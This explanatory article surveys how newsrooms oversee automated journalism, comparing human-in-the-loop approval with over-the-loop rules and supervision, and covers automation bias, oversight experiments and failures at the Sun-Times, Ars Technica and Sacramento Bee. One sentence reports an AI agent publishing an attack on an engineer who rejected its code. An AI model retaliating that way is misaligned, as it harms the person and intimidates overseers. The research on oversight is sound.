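# Human-in-the-loop and human-over-the-loop oversight of automated journalism and communication

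## What newsrooms automate, and the levels of human control

In automated journalism, software does some or all of the work of selecting news or producing it as text, audio or video. The software ranges from fill-in templates that turn a football score into a match report to language models that draft, summarise and translate. News organisations control it in two main ways. With a human in the loop, a person approves each item before it is published. With a human over the loop, the software publishes by default while a person sets its rules, watches it and corrects it.

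Some definitions of the field are narrower. In *On Controlled Change*, Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) quote a 2016 definition by the researcher Andreas Graefe that covers only stories that software generates "without human intervention". It leaves out the overseer, yet the 13 editors, journalists and innovation managers whom Dodds and colleagues interviewed in the Netherlands were writing guidelines, testing tools and supervising the results.

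### What the software does

Before anyone writes a story, newsrooms use algorithms to scan social-media posts for potential news and alert a reporter, as *Algorithms, Automation, and News* (Thurman, Lewis and Kunert, 2019) describes. Other programs turn structured data, chiefly sports results and company earnings, into thousands of stories. News recommender software selects or orders stories for a page, an app or an individual reader. Moderation tools screen readers' comments, and chatbots answer questions. By 2019 the BBC had launched nearly a dozen newsbots on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and its own site, partly to reach young people who were not coming to it for news.

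Journalists themselves use AI for more routine tasks. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* reports a survey of 1,004 journalists conducted between August and November 2024. At least once a month, 49% used AI to transcribe or caption, 33% to translate and 30% to check grammar or copy-edit. Only 16% used it to write headlines or other parts of an article, and 10% to produce a first draft. Press Gazette's *How are journalists using AI in 2026?* (2026) presents a newer survey by Cision, a company that sells media software. In that survey, the share of journalists who use no AI tools fell from 33% to 21% in a year. The top uses were still supporting tasks: brainstorming, research and transcription.

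Nearly all of these uses return their output to a journalist. A transcript, for example, goes to the reporter who made the recording, who will probably notice if it is nonsense. Recommendations and chatbot answers go straight to the public, so they most need a deliberate choice about human control. Most journalists never work with these two uses, because a few specialists usually run them centrally. For that reason, the UK researchers asked about them only at the level of the whole outlet.

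How much control a person can have depends on how the software produces its output. A template system fills gaps in prewritten sentences with figures and uses if-then rules to choose the wording. For example, a rule might print "rose" if profit exceeds last year's and "fell" otherwise. The Washington Post's Twitter bot for the 2016 Olympics, which Dodds and colleagues describe, used templates to report scores and medal counts. With fixed rules, the same data produce the same text, so an editor can check the template once and then focus mainly on the data. Diakopoulos (2019), in *Automating the News*, lists this dependence on data as a limit of the method. A language model, by contrast, composes new text from patterns it learned in training. Nobody can proofread that text before the model generates it, there is often no single right answer to check it against, and some of it may be fluent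 but made up.

An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out a multi-step task, such as finding, writing and checking a story, with little or no prompting between steps. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that agents generate intermediate steps faster than a person can meaningfully review them, and that an early mistake, such as a misreported search result, carries through the rest of the plan. An editor who reads only the finished article does not see the intermediate steps or how a mistake carried through them.

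### Where the "loop" comes from

The terms for human control are older than most newsroom software and come from fields with rather different problems. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces what may be one of the earliest drawings of a human in a control loop to the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-workers, who studied remotely operated machines. A sensor sends information to a controller, which sends instructions to a motor. The circuit can run by itself or include a human operator, who is then literally in the loop. Aviation researchers worried about the pilot's place in the same circuit, and in 1991 Charles Billings described "management by consent", in which the automation cannot proceed without the pilot's involvement. "On the loop" came later, in research on military systems, aircraft and vehicles, for a person who could intervene but does not have to.

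The debate on weapons was about who authorises the use of force. Enemark told the British Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that since 2012 the US government has defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". For machine-learning researchers, the human in the loop labels examples or gives feedback so that a model improves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user of an AI system is now supposed to fill all of these roles by preventing accidents, authorising serious actions and, often without thinking about it, supplying training data.

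Wilson and colleagues think people should use the loop metaphor far more sparingly. They argue that Sheridan's circuit returns to its starting point, but most deployed decision systems have no such return. Only interactive machine learning has a real loop, and its purpose is to teach the model, not to oversee it. They also note that in everyday use, keeping someone "in the loop" means passing on news without expecting them to act. By that standard, an editor who gets a copy of every automated story is in the loop but controls nothing. The vague phrase lets an organisation sound safe by mentioning a human without disclosing what the human does, a practice Wilson and colleagues call "humanwashing", after greenwashing.

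Critics of the "loop" metaphor are right, but it is probably too late to get rid of it. In the Reuters Institute survey, 44% of UK journalists said their outlet had protocols or guidelines on human oversight and control. The institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes newsrooms whose whole approach to governing AI starts from written principles, a cross-departmental committee and a human in the loop. The institute's *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?* includes the complaint that people assume responsible use must always mean a human in the loop and overlook other arrangements. To compare these arrangements, one has to know what the terms mean, but the official definitions differ.

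### Definitions that conflict

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published one of the plainer sets of definitions in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary guide for organisations that deploy AI. Human in the loop means the person keeps full control and the AI only recommends. No decision takes effect without an affirmative act by the person, as when a doctor asks software for possible diagnoses and then makes the diagnosis herself. Human out of the loop means the AI has full control and nobody can override it. The PDPC's example is an online shop's product recommendations.

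Human over the loop, which the PDPC treats as the same thing as human on the loop, gives the person a monitoring or supervisory role. She can take over when something unexpected happens, such as a model failure, and can adjust the system's parameters while it runs. Here the example is satellite navigation: the system plans the route, and the driver changes it on the way when she meets congestion. It is a slightly muddled example, because the system first offers several routes and waits for the driver to pick one. That part is approval. Only the rerouting is supervision. (The guide also ties the choice of level to how likely and how severe the harm would be.)

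Nine months earlier, an expert group advising the European Union had chosen a different set of terms in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019): human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The guidelines define in the loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which they say is often neither possible nor desirable. On the loop means the capability to intervene while people design the system and to monitor it in operation. In command means overseeing the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and deciding whether, when and how to use it. Because the first definition requires only the capability to intervene, a person who could step in at every decision, but need not, is in the loop by the EU group's wording and over the loop by Singapore's.

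Later texts differ even more in how they use the terms. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish "on the loop" from "over the loop", which Singapore merged. A person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes on exceptions, while a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and therefore sees harm to individuals late. A military ethics card, *Principles into Practice*, makes a similar distinction and adds a human "beside" the loop, who works as the system's partner. The meaning of "out of the loop" also varies. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), which is about software that writes code, an agent out of the loop still gets occasional guidance from a person, which Singapore's definition would rule out. A newsroom policy that promises "a human on the loop" could therefore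 mean an editor who watches the system and can stop it, or a manager who reads a monthly report.

### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies a person's role by what causes the output rather than by where she stands relative to a loop. The test takes a specific process, such as publishing earnings stories, and supposes that the person does nothing. If no output can then appear, her contribution is necessary, and she is in the loop as a gate. If the output appears anyway, but she could have prevented, changed or overridden it, she is a switch. Baum and Laux call that position "on the loop", and it corresponds to the broad sense of "over the loop".

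The test resolves the seemingly ambiguous case of a supervisor who monitors an item and leaves it unchanged. If the item needed her sign-off, she was a gate, even if she approved it routinely. If it did not, her inaction did not cause its publication. Baum and Laux still think her monitoring has value, because she would have stopped a defective item.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a much-used scale that ranks automation in ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". This is the only step on the scale that changes what happens when the human does nothing. Suppose the software drafts 300 earnings stories in an evening and the editor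 reviews 200 of them. The other 100 stay unpublished at level 5 but go out unread at level 6. If two in every hundred drafts contain an error, about two errors would then reach readers without anyone having had a chance to catch them.

A person can use a switch at different times. Baum and Laux call control synchronous when a person watches the system at work and can act before an item takes effect; a plainer name is live supervision. Asynchronous control is review after the fact, through logs, samples and audits, and it mostly changes what the system does next. The two differ in whether the person can still intervene before the item takes effect, however long that takes. Baum and Laux class decisions "released only after batch review" as live supervision with a delay, but if the release waits for the reviewer, then by their own test the review is a gate.

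Baum and Laux's remaining mode, anticipatory control, consists of bans, templates, thresholds and weights set in advance to limit what the system may do. To distinguish these rules from ordinary design choices, which also limit a system, they require that the rules apply to a system in live use, that they suit the particular setting, and that people can revise them after seeing how the system behaves.

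Other researchers have begun to use the distinction. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts it and concludes that a checkpoint people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

### One earnings story at every level

If a company loses $12 million in a quarter but the minus sign drops out when a data supplier sends the figures to a newsroom, template software can draft a story about a $12 million profit.

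| Level of control | Who acts, and when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | An editor compares the draft with the company's announcement, then publishes or rejects it | The draft waits in the queue and no reader sees it |
| Over the loop: live supervision | An editor watches the drafts arrive and has, say, five minutes to stop each one | The false profit goes out when the five minutes end |
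| Over the loop: after-the-fact review | An editor checks a sample the next morning, corrects the story and has the data feed repaired | The false story stays up, and the same fault spoils later ones |
| Over the loop: rules set in advance | Before the earnings season, an editor writes a rule that blocks any story in which a loss has become a profit | The software runs on the rules it already has, and the false profit goes out |
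| Out of the loop | Nobody, because no one has the means to override the system | The false profit goes out and stands |

Requiring an editor's approval before publication is the only form of control that protects readers when no editor acts, but it then holds back correct stories along with wrong ones. After-the-fact review works a little better in news than Baum and Laux's general account suggests, because an editor can correct a published article, while an auditor usually cannot reverse a decision that has already had its effect. However, the correction does not reach people who read the first version and moved on, or traders who acted on it.

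Real arrangements combine rows of the table. If the editor's rule sends a suspicious story to a person instead of blocking it, that person decides whether it runs, while the rest of the evening's stories are published under supervision. Baum and Laux make the same point with a self-driving car that needs the driver's approval to change lanes, reroutes on its own and brakes faster than anyone could react, so the driver has a different degree of control over each function. "Our journalism has a human in the loop" is therefore hardly ever a complete description without specifying which items and which step. The EU group's "in command" is a level above the whole table and belongs to whoever decided that software should write earnings stories at all.

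How well a person checks the system depends on how they form their judgment as well as on their position in the chain. The editor in the first row reads the company's announcement and forms her own view, while another editor in the same position might see only the draft and a confidence score. Baum and Laux treat this difference as a dimension separate from position. In their terms, the first editor and the software have complementary intelligence, because she could have reached her judgment without the system. The second editor is closer to what they call hybrid intelligence, where a person's judgment could not have the same content without the system's representations. They warn that hybrid intelligence reduces the independence an overseer needs.

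A night editor who approves stories for eight hours is part of the process she is also supposed to monitor, so she may be badly placed to notice when the process as a whole is going wrong. Baum and Laux suggest having someone else look for patterns across many items, and building tools that show the editor where her approvals differ from an independent benchmark.

Editorial decisions can be data-driven or expert-driven at any level of control where a person has a say. A data-driven decision rests wholly or mainly on measured or predicted audience behaviour, such as clicks or likely subscriptions, while an expert-driven decision rests on the professional judgment of journalists and editors. For example, an editor who approves every item on a homepage may simply be following click data, and a recommender that publishes by default may use weights that editors debated for weeks.

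## Why human checkers miss errors

An editor's approval protects readers only from the errors she notices. Suppose a model puts an error in a share *e* of its drafts, and the person who checks them catches and fixes a share *d* of the faulty ones. Then:

published error rate = *e*(1 − *d*)

If a model gets 10% of its items wrong and an editor catches 80% of those, 2% of published items contain an error. Suppose the newsroom then switches to a model that gets only 2% wrong, but the editor has come to trust the drafts and catches only 30% of the errors. The published error rate is then 1.4%. The model's error rate has fallen by 80%, but the published rate has fallen by only 30%. If the editor had still caught 80% of the errors, the published rate would have fallen to 0.4%.

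These numbers are invented, but *d* might plausibly fall along with *e*. With the old model, the editor finds a mistake in about one draft in 12. With the new one, a perfect checker would find a mistake in only one draft in 50, and if she catches 30% of the mistakes, she finds one in every 167 drafts. At 40 drafts a shift, she goes about four shifts between catches, and each draft in which she finds no mistake gives her more reason to trust the next.

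The better model is still worth having. Even if the editor stopped reading, 2% of items would go out with an error, which is no worse than before. But the newsroom believes the editor catches 80% of errors, when the editor now catches only 30%. It may also use the time it saves to publish more. If it publishes 43% more items, as many errors will reach readers as before.

Few newsrooms publish the figures that the formula needs. The technology site CNET came close in January 2023. *AI in journalism*, a running list of mistakes and scandals (Tobitt, 2026), describes how CNET's editors outlined 77 short financial explainers, had an AI tool draft them, and then expanded and edited the drafts. After someone spotted errors in one story, the site audited all 77 and corrected 41. Even if all 77 drafts had errors, the editors had fixed at most 36 of the drafts, so *d* was at most 47%. This assumes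 that the editors added no mistakes of their own, though CNET's editor-in-chief spoke of both human and AI errors. She also said that only a small number of the stories needed substantial correction. The models are far better now, but nobody has published a comparable audit showing that editors have become much better at catching errors.

### How approval becomes routine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or even when one has evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms known from aviation and other monitoring work: people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and they act on wrong advice. An editor might not notice that a draft leaves out a company's profit warning, or might approve a wrong profit figure. The omission is probably harder to catch, because the draft contains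 no sentence for her to doubt.

The bias can come from a rational choice, not just from laziness. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that it is especially likely when a system works well, because it then makes sense for a busy person to turn her attention elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for a while, not paying attention becomes a habit, which psychologists call "learned carelessness".

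Errors are harder to catch in fluent text, because a clumsy draft prompts a second look. Clean copy in the house style used to be decent evidence that a colleague had already worked on a story, but language models can reproduce the style without that work. In *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) argue that editors therefore assume a text reflects the newsroom's values when it only uses the newsroom's vocabulary, including phrases such as "according to sources".

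Effort also affects whether checkers correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotating data checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Annotating data differs from editing, but a newsroom's publishing software creates the same imbalance when approving a draft takes one click and correcting it means finding the source, rewriting the sentence and perhaps rethinking the story. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI at Czech Television, told the Reuters Institute that it is easy not to open the snippets that show where an AI answer came from.

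Even a diligent editor starts from the machine's version of the story, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and then notices mainly the facts that fit it. Suppose an automated draft about a company's results leads with a 6% rise in revenue. The editor confirms the figure in the company's announcement and approves the story, without asking whether the 400 job cuts on page nine should have been the lead. A fact-check would not catch this, because every sentence in the draft is accurate.

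Finally, checking is dull. The eight statistics tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each had to review at least five conversations a week, which is a light load by newsroom standards, but they still called the work "tiring", "boring" and "like a chore", and one eventually did not want to read any more. They were bothered most by not knowing whether their comments changed anything. The tutors were reviewing after the fact, whereas an editor who stops a bad story can see what she prevented, though she seldom has that satisfaction if errors are rare.

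Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll, told the Reuters Institute that staff now go through AI-assisted copy with a "fine-tooth comb", including material they would once have published comfortably, and that this is tiring them. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, worried that the extra work was falling to middle managers who had no capacity for it.

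### What experiments have found

The most detailed recent evidence comes from puzzles rather than newsrooms. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants, who answered seven questions that each had an intuitive but wrong answer. In a classic example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could choose to consult ChatGPT in a chat window. Without telling them, Shaw and Nave had set it to give the right answer to some questions and the intuitive wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short explanation.

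In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants who had the assistant consulted it on a little over half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People with no assistant got 46% of the questions right. Those who had one got 71% right when it was set to be correct and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which a person stops working out an answer and adopts the machine's. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone deliberately hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps judging the result. Having the assistant also raised confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, and confidence did not fall significantly among those who had received more wrong answers.

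The second experiment, with 485 people, limited half of them to 30 seconds per question. Under this limit, accuracy without the assistant fell from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, accuracy on the questions where it was wrong fell from 20% to 12%. The time limit did not make people noticeably more likely to follow a wrong answer once they had asked for it, but more of those who rejected the wrong answer failed to find the right one. An editor on deadline could similarly suspect that a sentence is wrong but have no time to work out what it should say.

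In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make the 450 participants more alert by giving some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and telling them immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the control group, and their accuracy on the questions where the assistant was wrong rose from 31% to 46%. However, the same treatment raised accuracy without the assistant to 64%, so motivated people still did much worse with a faulty assistant than without one.

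These numbers may not apply to a newsroom. The participants were not answering for anything they published, the questions were chosen because people tend to get them wrong, and the assistant was wrong about half the time. Editors have professional habits and usually a source document to check against, but they also see far fewer errors, which should make them less watchful. It is hard to say whether they would do better or worse than the participants overall. The result about confidence seems most likely to transfer, because it suggests that checkers are poor judges of how carefully they are checking.

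It also fits older research. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, all from before July 2023, that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, which would include approving a draft, while content creation tasks showed gains. Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives a rough update. If the assistant was right half the time, people who had it scored about 51% overall, barely more than the assistant's own 50%.

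Direct tests on journalists are few and small. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) followed two professional television journalists in the US who each made three short social-media videos with an AI tool that suggested framings and scripts. An experienced editor then reviewed the videos and found six major problems and eight minor ones. Four of the major problems and five of the minor ones had come from the AI, and the journalists had not caught them before filming. In one script, a character offered to start "training my own railings". When the editor asked whether this was a local expression, the journalist answered, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

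The study counted only the errors that survived editing, so nobody can calculate *d* from it. Both journalists said they had edited about half of the scripts, so they did catch some errors. They also improved quickly, and neither needed any edits on the third video once the editor had pointed out what to look for. A larger group of students in the same project also improved, but more slowly. This is encouraging for obvious errors, such as empty dialogue and odd phrases, but it is unclear whether coaching helps as much with a false date that looks plausible.

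The Dutch journalists and editors whom Dodds and colleagues interviewed consider themselves alert to these problems. They described AI as a tool and said they remained aware of its limits, and some had drawn up a wish list for the IT department of ways to use it. This is some evidence against the idea that newsrooms are adopting AI without thinking about the risks. But interviews record how vigilant people believe they are, and the journalist with the railings would presumably also have claimed to be alert.

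### Four failures and the checks behind them

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list recommending books that do not exist. It appeared in Heat Index, a supplement the papers had licensed from Hearst's syndication company, King Features. A freelance writer had used AI to produce the list, although King Features banned its writers from using AI to create content. Everyone assumed that somebody had edited the supplement. A spokesman for the Sun-Times's owner told 404 Media that nobody there reviewed such inserts, because they came from a newspaper publisher and the company assumed the publisher had already edited them. The Inquirer's newsroom was not involved either, and Fortune (2025) could not establish who at King Features was responsible for editing the writer's work.

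The arrangement predated the AI. In *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*, Telander quotes the Sun-Times's chief executive, who wrote that when she started in 2024 she "didn't deeply investigate the editions" before approving them. Each organisation trusted a check that it supposed another was making. It would be a stretch to call this automation bias, since no checker saw the AI's output.

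That same month the Danish newspaper Politiken ran a fact box that credited an author with the wrong prizes and books. The paper's procedures always required human control and approval. But according to Tobitt, someone had used an open AI tool instead of the paper's own, which draws on its archive, and nobody verified the result.

On February 13, 2026, Ars Technica, a technology site with a written AI policy and years of coverage of AI's failings, published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer who had rejected code from what appeared to be an AI agent and then found that the agent had published an attack on him. The article quoted Shambaugh's blog, but 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that some of the quotations did not appear in the blog. Shambaugh himself pointed this out, and the site retracted the article.

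In *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Dupré reports that the reporter, Benj Edwards, said he was working from bed with a fever and little sleep when he tried an experimental AI tool to pull verbatim passages from the blog into his outline. When the tool refused, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and somehow ended up with a paraphrase in his notes. He then used it as a quotation without checking it against the blog.

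Ars Technica's rule banned AI-generated material unless the site labelled it and used it for demonstration. Edwards had written the article himself, so he probably did not think he was close to breaking the rule. The AI-generated words got into his notes, and in the draft they looked like any other quotation. His co-author, who had no part in the mistake, could have read the finished article closely and noticed nothing odd. Only comparing each quotation with the blog would have caught the error. The site has since changed its rule to bar reporters from using AI to generate, extract or summarise anything that they then attribute to a named source.

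The Sacramento Bee's owner, McClatchy, has a tool called the Content Scaling Agent that turns reporters' stories into alternate versions for different audiences. In April 2026 the paper used it on a story about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress, and one sentence in the new version mixed up the experiences of different women. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that the journalists behind the original story had reviewed the new version, as company policy requires, but missed the error.

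The reviewers had done the reporting themselves, so they were well qualified to check the article. That may also have worked against them, because people who know what a sentence should mean tend to read it that way. McClatchy had told its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", which gave them less reason to look for changed facts. *CJR* suggests another reason for the missed error, that the tool had created a new layer of work. The company disputes that there was an error. It says the reviewers confirmed the article as factual, and that an editor later changed a line because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. The paper removed the line without publishing a correction.

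Of these four cases, only the Bee's clearly shows a person reading an AI draft at the approval step and letting a problem through. Such misses may be no rarer than skipped checks, because skipped checks cause more scandal and the public is likely to overlook an error that a careful reader has already overlooked. The New York Times took more than two weeks to correct a quotation that an AI tool had invented for the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre.

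### Blame without control

After most of these failures, one person bore the consequences. Ars Technica fired Edwards, and King Features dropped its freelancer. In its note on the Poilievre quotation, the Times said that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. Such cases can fit a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little real control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

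Whether someone is a crumple zone depends on how much control they had. Sterz and colleagues hold a person morally responsible for an outcome if she had the power to change it, knew enough about her situation, and could decide on an action and follow through. Edwards could have opened the blog and compared the quotations, and he took full responsibility. His illness made the last condition harder to meet, but not by enough to make him a crumple zone. The Bee's reporters are closer to being one because, although they had the power and knowledge to fix the sentence, someone else had decided that the tool would rewrite their story and that they would have to check it.

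A clearer case is Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter in Cleveland, who found her byline on a story that Cleveland.com had published while she was on her honeymoon. Tobitt reports that she had neither written nor reviewed it. The site said it had added her name by mistake and moved the story to a desk that uses AI tools to help produce its content. If the story had been wrong, readers would have blamed someone who met none of the three conditions.

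Sorrentino and colleagues think that this mismatch will become normal. They use a review of 209 sources to define editorial authority as the right to decide what appears, the standing to say what is true, and the duty to answer for it. They argue that journalists keep the duty while the other two gradually pass to language models without any policy to that effect, which turns the journalist from an author into a validator. The model supplies the first framing of a story, and its house style suggests that the framing reflects the newsroom's values. Changing that framing often takes more effort than writing from scratch. If the tool adds that its choice of sources "ensures balance", the editor has a reason to feel that she has checked. When something goes wrong, the organisation can point to the human in the loop.

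Each step is plausible, and several occurred in the Sacramento case. The review is weaker as evidence that the drift is already happening. It is an interpretation of other people's work, much of it from outside journalism, and Sorrentino and colleagues say that another team might have organised the material differently. They do cite studies of journalists who followed an algorithm's preferences even though they knew it was unreliable. But journalists still use AI mainly for supporting tasks, and transcribing an interview or checking grammar doesn't change how a story is framed. The argument is strongest where AI writes the first draft, and a newsroom could test it by comparing how often its editors change the angle of AI drafts and human drafts.

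### What a checker needs

Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight works only if the checker meets the three conditions for being responsible and also wants to do the job properly. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so a checker can meet these four conditions well enough to check sports results but not a report on a court case.

| Condition | For an editor who approves AI drafts | What weakens it |
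|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can stop or change a story, and the system obeys | A veto that lasts seconds; a "reject" button that nobody acts on |
| Epistemic access | She has the source material and knows how the tool tends to fail | Time pressure; anchoring on the draft; missing links to sources |
| Self-control | She can keep her attention on the task and act on what she sees | Exhaustion; long runs of clean drafts |
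| Fitting intentions | She wants to find errors | Targets for volume; a manager who treats rejections as delays |

Most newsroom policies give editors the power to stop a story but cover little else. Sensible measures can also backfire. Holding editors accountable may make them more attentive, but requiring them to file a report only when they overrule the system gives them a reason to agree with it.

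The most direct remedy is to have people form a view before they see the machine's. Sterz and colleagues cite research on AI-supported decisions which found that making people think about a case first partly countered anchoring, but also made them like the system less. In a newsroom, the editor could read the company's announcement and write down the headline she expects before opening the draft. This would probably have caught the missing job cuts. It also takes up much of the time the draft was meant to save, so it makes sense for a few important stories but hardly for 300 earnings reports.

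Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers twice as often when they were given rewards and immediate feedback. The experiment introduced both together, so it does not show which one caused the increase. Feedback is also hard to provide in news, because nobody knows at the time which drafts are wrong. The closest substitute would be to plant known errors in the queue and remove any that the editor misses before they are published. This would also let a newsroom measure *d* instead of guessing it. Sterz and colleagues recommend related training in which people practise on a system's real mistakes, but note that the benefits of training and of confidence scores have been inconsistent.

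Researchers disagree about whether explanations help people catch errors. Shaw and Nave suggest that confidence scores, uncertainty indicators or transparent explanations might prompt people to think. Sorrentino and colleagues cite studies in which explanations increased over-reliance because people felt they understood the output. Shaw and Nave did not test their suggestion, and every wrong answer in their experiments came with an explanation, so for now the sceptics have the better case. A link to a claim's source passage is safer than an explanation, provided the editor opens it.

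Better software can make the work less tedious. When the tutors got a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues, they found the task more stimulating and less lonely. But they still doubted whether it mattered, and the researchers concluded that no interface could fix this unless the tutors' comments visibly changed the system.

Some errors show up only in patterns across many items, and Baum and Laux want someone to look for these patterns. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gave the Reuters Institute the example of a translation tool that tends to use male pronouns. A checker couldn't detect this tendency from one text but would see it immediately across 10,000.

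Scroll has responded to fatigue in the simplest way, by limiting how much AI-assisted output it expects its staff to review. This is reasonable, but its effect is unknown because the Reuters Institute gives neither the size of the limit nor error counts from before and after. The effect also depends on what happens to the drafts above the limit. Suppose 2% of drafts contain an error, and an editor who reads 100 drafts catches 30% of the errors. On average, she misses 1.4 errors. If she reads only 50 drafts and catches 60% of the errors, she misses 0.4. The total stays at 0.4 if the other 50 drafts are held for later, but publishing them unread adds one error on average and brings it back to 1.4.

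## Letting the system publish under rules and supervision

### Earnings and earthquakes

A newsroom that publishes drafts nobody has read needs another way to keep errors rare. An early example is the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, which began using template software in July 2014 to write stories about companies' quarterly results. At first, editors checked every story and reported errors to the software's maker. From October, most of these stories went to AP's customers without anyone at the agency reading them first. AP's reporters had produced about 300 earnings stories a quarter, and the software raised the number to more than 3,000.

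In *Automated Content Production*, a chapter of *Automating the News*, Diakopoulos quotes AP business editor Lisa Gibbs as saying that the error rate was lower than it had been with human reporters. Software does not mistype or miscalculate, and the errors that remain usually come from the data. Fixing the template or feed once corrects every later story. But automated stories fail in ways that a tired reporter's would not, through missing figures or context, so editors have to learn to look for different mistakes.

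Even correct data can produce a false story. In July 2015 an AP story reported that Netflix's share price had fallen by 71% since the start of the year. The price had about doubled, as Graefe explains in his 2016 guide to automated journalism, but Netflix had just split each share into seven. Each new share was therefore worth about two-sevenths of the January price, or 29%, and the software, which had no rule for share splits, reported a fall of 71%. A crude plausibility check, such as holding any story in which a large company's shares have moved by more than half, would have sent this one to an editor.

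The Los Angeles Times had a similar problem with Quakebot, a program that writes short reports on earthquakes from data that the US Geological Survey (USGS) sends out. Its code sets how strong a quake must be to deserve a story. On June 21, 2017, Quakebot reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara that had actually happened in 1925. Researchers had been correcting the quake's recorded location, and the correction went out as a new alert, dated 2025.

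The USGS is about as good a source on earthquakes as there is, so a rule requiring an official source would not have helped. The minimum magnitude did not help either, because a false report of a major quake exceeds it more easily than a report of a real but small one. Quakebot needed a check that the quake had happened within the past hour or so. The paper could also have held every report of a quake above magnitude 6 until an editor had checked it by phone, although that would delay the story when readers most need it. Later Quakebot stories carried a note that a Times editor had reviewed them before publication.

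Both newsrooms had good reasons to take some risk. Quakebot quickly alerted readers to possible danger and freed the reporter who used to write up minor tremors to investigate which buildings were unsafe. AP's stories reached investors in companies that the agency had never covered. Diakopoulos cites a study of 2,433 such companies, about two-thirds of which received automated coverage within a year. Trading volume in the covered companies rose by about 11% relative to the rest. So people act on these stories, which is a reason both to publish them and to worry about false ones.

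### Rules set in advance

Rules take the least work of the three forms of over-the-loop control that Baum and Laux distinguish, because an editor writes a rule once and it applies to every text the system produces. Template software first selects and orders the facts, then chooses the words, and finally handles the grammar. Editors can set rules at the first two stages. A rule at the first stage might make a late comeback the lead of a match report, while one at the second might stop a verb from appearing twice. Some of these choices raise ethical questions that are easy to miss. For example, the Norwegian News Agency considered describing a local team's defeat more gently for readers in the team's home town.

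RADAR, a British project that turns public data into local stories, shows how many stories such checking can cover. Four writers produced 15 templates a week, each of which could generate 250 local versions. Four people can check 15 templates line by line, but they couldn't carefully read the 3,750 stories those templates could produce each week. The drawback is that a misleading phrase in one template can be repeated in all 250 versions.

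A language model has no template to review, so the rules have to limit its subjects, its sources or which of its drafts may be published. Some small outlets now run this way, with AI agents at nearly every step. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026), a Reuters Institute feature, cites a database that lists about 30 such outlets worldwide.

Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, is among the most automated. Every morning two agents, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, gather news independently, and automated checks filter what they find. The system then picks the stories and writes them under a public editorial charter. Separate AI verifiers check the facts and block any article in which they detect a mistake. A final agent writes an editorial explaining the day's choices. The publisher, a software developer named Emilio Salmeri, sets the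 rules but does not select, read or approve anything before it appears.

The charter bans crime and court reporting, medical advice and dosages, and anything that would make a minor identifiable. Salmeri told Kahn that he had put the strictest rules where his own responsibility was greatest. This is sensible, since a wrong name in a court report can do far more harm than a wrong score in a match report. A ban is also easier to enforce than a demand for accuracy, because software can recognise a dosage far more reliably than it can check whether the dosage is right.

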